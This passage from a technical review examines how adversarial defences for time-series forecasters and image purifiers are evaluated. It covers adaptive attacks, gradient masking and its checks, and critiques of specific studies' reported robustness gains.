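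In the earlier example of training on a fixed set of attacks, the forecaster changed from $2x_{10}-x_9$ to $x_{10}+x_9-x_8$. Suppose engineers also add a filter that replaces each reading with the average of itself and the reading before it. The whole system then forecasts

$$0.5\,x_{10}+x_9-0.5\,x_7$$

With a budget of 0.1, the old attack raises $x_{10}$ and lowers $x_9$, which moves the defended forecast by 0.05, compared with 0.3 before the defence. A new attack on the retrained forecaster moves it by 0.15, and an attack on the whole system moves it by 0.2. Testing only with the old attack would make the defence appear to remove 83% of the damage, when it removes a third against the attack on the whole system.

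Some defences need only two of these tests. Adversarial training adds no sanitiser, so a fresh attack on the retrained forecaster also attacks the whole system. A denoising autoencoder (DAE) usually sits in front of an unchanged forecaster, so a fresh attack on that forecaster is no stronger a test than reused data.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that resisting an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum, because a claim of robustness covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has tried. The measured error is therefore only a lower limit on the worst-case error.

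Another recommendation is to find the most damaging attack for each input before averaging the errors. Suppose one attack causes errors of 8 and 2 MW on two windows, and another causes errors of 3 and 7 MW. Each attack causes an average error of 5 MW, but an attacker who picks the more damaging one for each window causes an average error of 7.5 MW.

### How gradients become hidden

An attack on the whole system can still fail because of gradient masking, in which harmful inputs exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

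One cause is a step that has no useful derivative, such as the rounding in quantised networks. Suppose a sanitiser rounds readings to three bits and the forecaster repeats the newest reading. A reading of 0.45 becomes 0.429, the gradient is zero, and FGSM does nothing. Athalye and colleagues run the real sanitiser D when computing the forecast, but treat it as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient:

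$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(f(D(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_z\mathcal{L}\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=D(x)}$$

In the example, an attacker who wants a higher forecast now knows to raise the reading. At ε = 0.1 the reading becomes 0.55, which rounds to 0.571, and the forecast rises by 0.143. If D changes its input too much for this approximation to work, the attacker can train a smooth network to imitate D and use that network's gradients instead.

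Randomness is another cause. With randomised smoothing or a pool of models, the gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker can average over many draws, because the gradient of an average forecast is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+e)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x+e)\big]$$

Gradients can also vanish in long calculations or when an LSTM's gates saturate (stay very close to 0 or 1). A small gradient doesn't hinder a gradient-sign attack, which uses only the sign. But in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a gate's output rounds to exactly 1 when its input exceeds about 17, so its computed derivative is exactly 0. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic can recover the sign.

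### Telling hidden gradients from robustness

Evaluators look for results that should be impossible if the attack is working well. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues give several checks, which for a forecaster become:

- BIM or PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM with the same budget.
- The error should grow with ε and eventually become very large.
- Doubling the number of steps should not change the result.
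- Black-box attacks and random noise should do less damage than white-box attacks.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a large gap between results under single-step and stronger attacks is suspicious. Some of its image classifiers trained with single-step attacks at a large ε showed such signs.

A check can fail even when gradients aren't hidden. Poor attack settings can cause this, and so can a forecaster that ignores its inputs, because its error is the same at every ε. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found odd results in tests of a group of image classifiers. They suspected the attacks, which took only ten steps of ε/10, because they considered this too few to find the strongest changes. Su and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same settings on forecasters.

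A defence that passes every check on the list from Athalye and colleagues may still be vulnerable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases. The checks can reveal a weak evaluation, but they can't replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

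### What happened when researchers attacked image purification

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It studies purification, the image equivalent of input sanitisation, in which a neural network compresses and reconstructs each picture before it is passed to a classifier. Some of the compression models fill in plausible details, such as the texture of leaves, to make the reconstruction look realistic.

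The table gives the classifier's accuracy at ε = 4/255, mostly under ten-step attacks. The last three columns show results for attacks on the whole system. These attacks use the compression model's exact gradients, treat the model as if it left its input unchanged, or take gradients from a network trained to imitate it.

| Compression model | No attack | Classifier alone | Exact gradients | "No change" gradients | Imitation network |
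|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior's exact gradients gave an attacker almost no useful information. The attack that used them made Hyperprior look almost perfectly robust, and it did about equally badly when Räber and colleagues replaced the gradients with random numbers. Using gradients from the imitation network instead reduced accuracy to 1%. Exact gradients worked best against the other three models, so an evaluator who tried only one kind of attack on the whole system would have misjudged at least one defence.

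Attacking the classifier alone, which is like attacking a forecaster without its DAE, reduced accuracy by only about two points for HiFiC and high-realism CRDR. Attacking the whole system reduced it by 50 and 26 points respectively.

On a sample of 5,000 images, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR, which had given the best result, fell from 36.1% with 10 attack steps to 23.3% with 50, 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400. The low-realism version fell to 7.7% with 400 steps. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides genuine robustness and doesn't merely hide gradients.

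The evidence supports an advantage for realism, but the remaining 19.2% may still be too high. The loss varied much more unevenly around the input with either version of CRDR than with the classifier alone, which suggests that both versions partly hide gradients. The imitation network was also sometimes more effective than the exact gradients at ε = 16/255, which again suggests hidden gradients.

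A slow defence is also hard to test, and it can seem robust because few evaluators have the computing time to run enough attack steps. One purifier based on a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, took over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. Forecasters and their DAEs are usually small, so their evaluators rarely have this problem.

### A forecaster and a detector under attack together

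Among studies of forecasters, Anand and Pappas come closest to an adaptive test of a detector. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model. Each of its layers contains linear recurrences of the form

$$s_{k+1}=As_k+Bu_k,\qquad v_k=Cs_k$$

where $u_k$ is the input, $s_k$ the state and $v_k$ the output. The one-unit forecaster described earlier is the case with A = 0.8 and B = 0.2. Spacetime's encoder reads the look-back window, and its decoder produces the forecasts, feeding its own predictions back in.

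Without the nonlinear layers, the forecasts are simply Hu, where u is the window and H a fixed matrix. Anand and Pappas show that the largest shift from an input change with an L2 norm of 1 is then

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le1}\lVert H\delta\rVert_2=\sigma_{\max}(H)$$

the largest singular value of H. The entries of H contain powers of the encoder's matrix A, up to the length of the window, and powers of the decoder's feedback matrix, up to the forecast horizon. If the largest eigenvalue of A is 1.05, an 84-hour window can amplify an early change about 60 times, while an eigenvalue of 0.95 shrinks it to about 1%. An LSTM's forget gate can't exceed 1, so the direct route through its cell state can't amplify changes in this way.

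Anand and Pappas tested this on a simplified linear forecaster of a noisy sine wave. The error under attack grew with both the window and the horizon, as predicted. However, the encoder's largest eigenvalue was only 0.87 to 0.93 in the longer-window test, so it can't have caused exponential growth there. The reported eigenvalues would fit the theory better if they were swapped between the two experiments.

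In the main experiments, the attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and its threshold δ. The attack takes repeated steps along the full gradient and stops before the detector's score passes δ. The extra training on these attacks, which follows ordinary training, in principle solves

$$\min_f\ \max_{a\in S}\ \text{mean squared error of } f(x+a)$$

where S is the set of attacks that do not increase the rate of alarms. In practice, stopping at the threshold may miss the maximum, because a better attack could change direction there and continue.

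The first test predicts one customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours. Anand and Pappas compared two detectors. One is an autoencoder that measures how badly it reconstructs the window, and the other measures the forecast error. The comparison also includes an attack with an ordinary limit on the input change. Before the extra training, the clean MAE was 48.18 kW. The last column is calculated from the others.

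| Limit on the attack | Clean MAE | Attack size (L2 norm) | Attacked MAE | Attacked MAE per unit of attack | Added MAE per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder detector | 46.36 | 634 | 224.86 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Forecast-error detector | 46.20 | 236 | 107.87 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary input limit | 46.35 | 397 | 153.91 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Anand and Pappas conclude that training against the autoencoder detector makes a model about 10% more robust than training with the ordinary limit, since 0.35 is about 10% below 0.39. But these ratios include the clean error, which contributes less when the attack is larger. Subtracting the clean error reverses the order, so the table doesn't support their conclusion. The table also omits the original forecaster's error under attack, which is needed to see how much the extra training helped.

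For three other datasets, the attacks were the same size before and after the extra training, so the errors can be compared directly. The MAE under attack fell by 5% for road traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for daily births in the United States. For river flow, the clean error fell by more, from 10.62 to 7.35, so the error added by the attack rose from 1.44 to 2.75. For births, the attack had added only 1.2 to an error of 379 before the extra training. Extra training on clean data might have produced much of the improvement on both of these datasets.

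A simpler attack also raises doubts about the gradient-based one. Anand and Pappas multiply the whole window by a single factor, chosen so that the forecast error stays just below the detector's threshold. If the forecasts scale with the window, this factor is roughly

$$1\pm\frac{\delta}{\lVert y\rVert_2}$$

where y is the list of true future values. For a customer using about 700 kW and a threshold of 400, the attacker would raise every reading by about 16%. The attack needs a good guess of the future values but no access to the forecaster.

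The next table compares the two attacks on the original forecasters. The threshold limits the L2 norm of the 12 forecast errors, so an undetected attack can cause an MAE of at most δ/√12, shown in the last column.

| Data | Clean MAE | PGD | Rescaling | Largest undetected MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 | 0.289 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 | 1,299 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 | 2.89 |

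An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat PGD. Gradient masking is unlikely to be the explanation, because Spacetime uses only smooth functions. On the traffic and births data, PGD stopped far below the error the detector allowed, so its steps were probably too small or too few. On river flow, even the clean error is above the detector's limit, so the detector would often raise an alarm without any attack. The comparison on that dataset is therefore of little use.

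The defence trains the forecasters on PGD attacks, but Anand and Pappas do not report how the forecasters perform against rescaling after that training.

### How researchers tested defended forecasters

The table applies the same standards to the main studies of recurrent forecasters, with Spacetime for comparison. "Unclear" means the paper does not state which model supplied the gradients for testing the defence.

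| Study and defence | Source of the test attacks | Checks on the attack | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues, adversarial training | Whole defended system | Doubling the 100 steps did not help; noise did less damage | Black-box transfer attacks |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, adversarial training | Unclear | BIM beat FGSM and error grew with ε, but only on undefended models | Black-box attacks; effect of more steps |
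| *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, adversarial training | Undefended forecaster (reused data) | FGSM beat BIM and PGD on power data | Fresh attacks; clean error after training |
| Min and colleagues, DAE | Forecaster alone, or a substitute | PGD beat FGSM and white-box beat black-box, but only without a defence | Attacks on the DAE and forecaster together |
| Min and colleagues, adversarial training | Unclear, or a substitute | As for the DAE | Whether the attacks were recomputed |
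| Santana and colleagues, detector and replacement | Separate logistic regression | Error without the detector mostly grew with ε | Attacks designed to avoid or trigger the detector |
| Anand and Pappas, training against a detector | Forecaster and detector; unclear whether recomputed after training | Rescaling beat PGD | Rescaling attacks after training |

Only Heinrich and colleagues clearly attacked the whole defended system and also checked that more steps would not strengthen the attack. Their defence reduced the LSTM's error under attack by just 2%. Their forecaster was hard to attack in the first place, so the larger gains reported elsewhere may still be real, but nobody has confirmed them with an equally strong test.

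A DAE still needs to be tested against the attack on $f(D(x))$ described earlier. A detector needs to be tested against two new attacks. One maximises the forecast error while keeping the detection score below the threshold, and the other triggers alarms when the replacement data would give a bad forecast.
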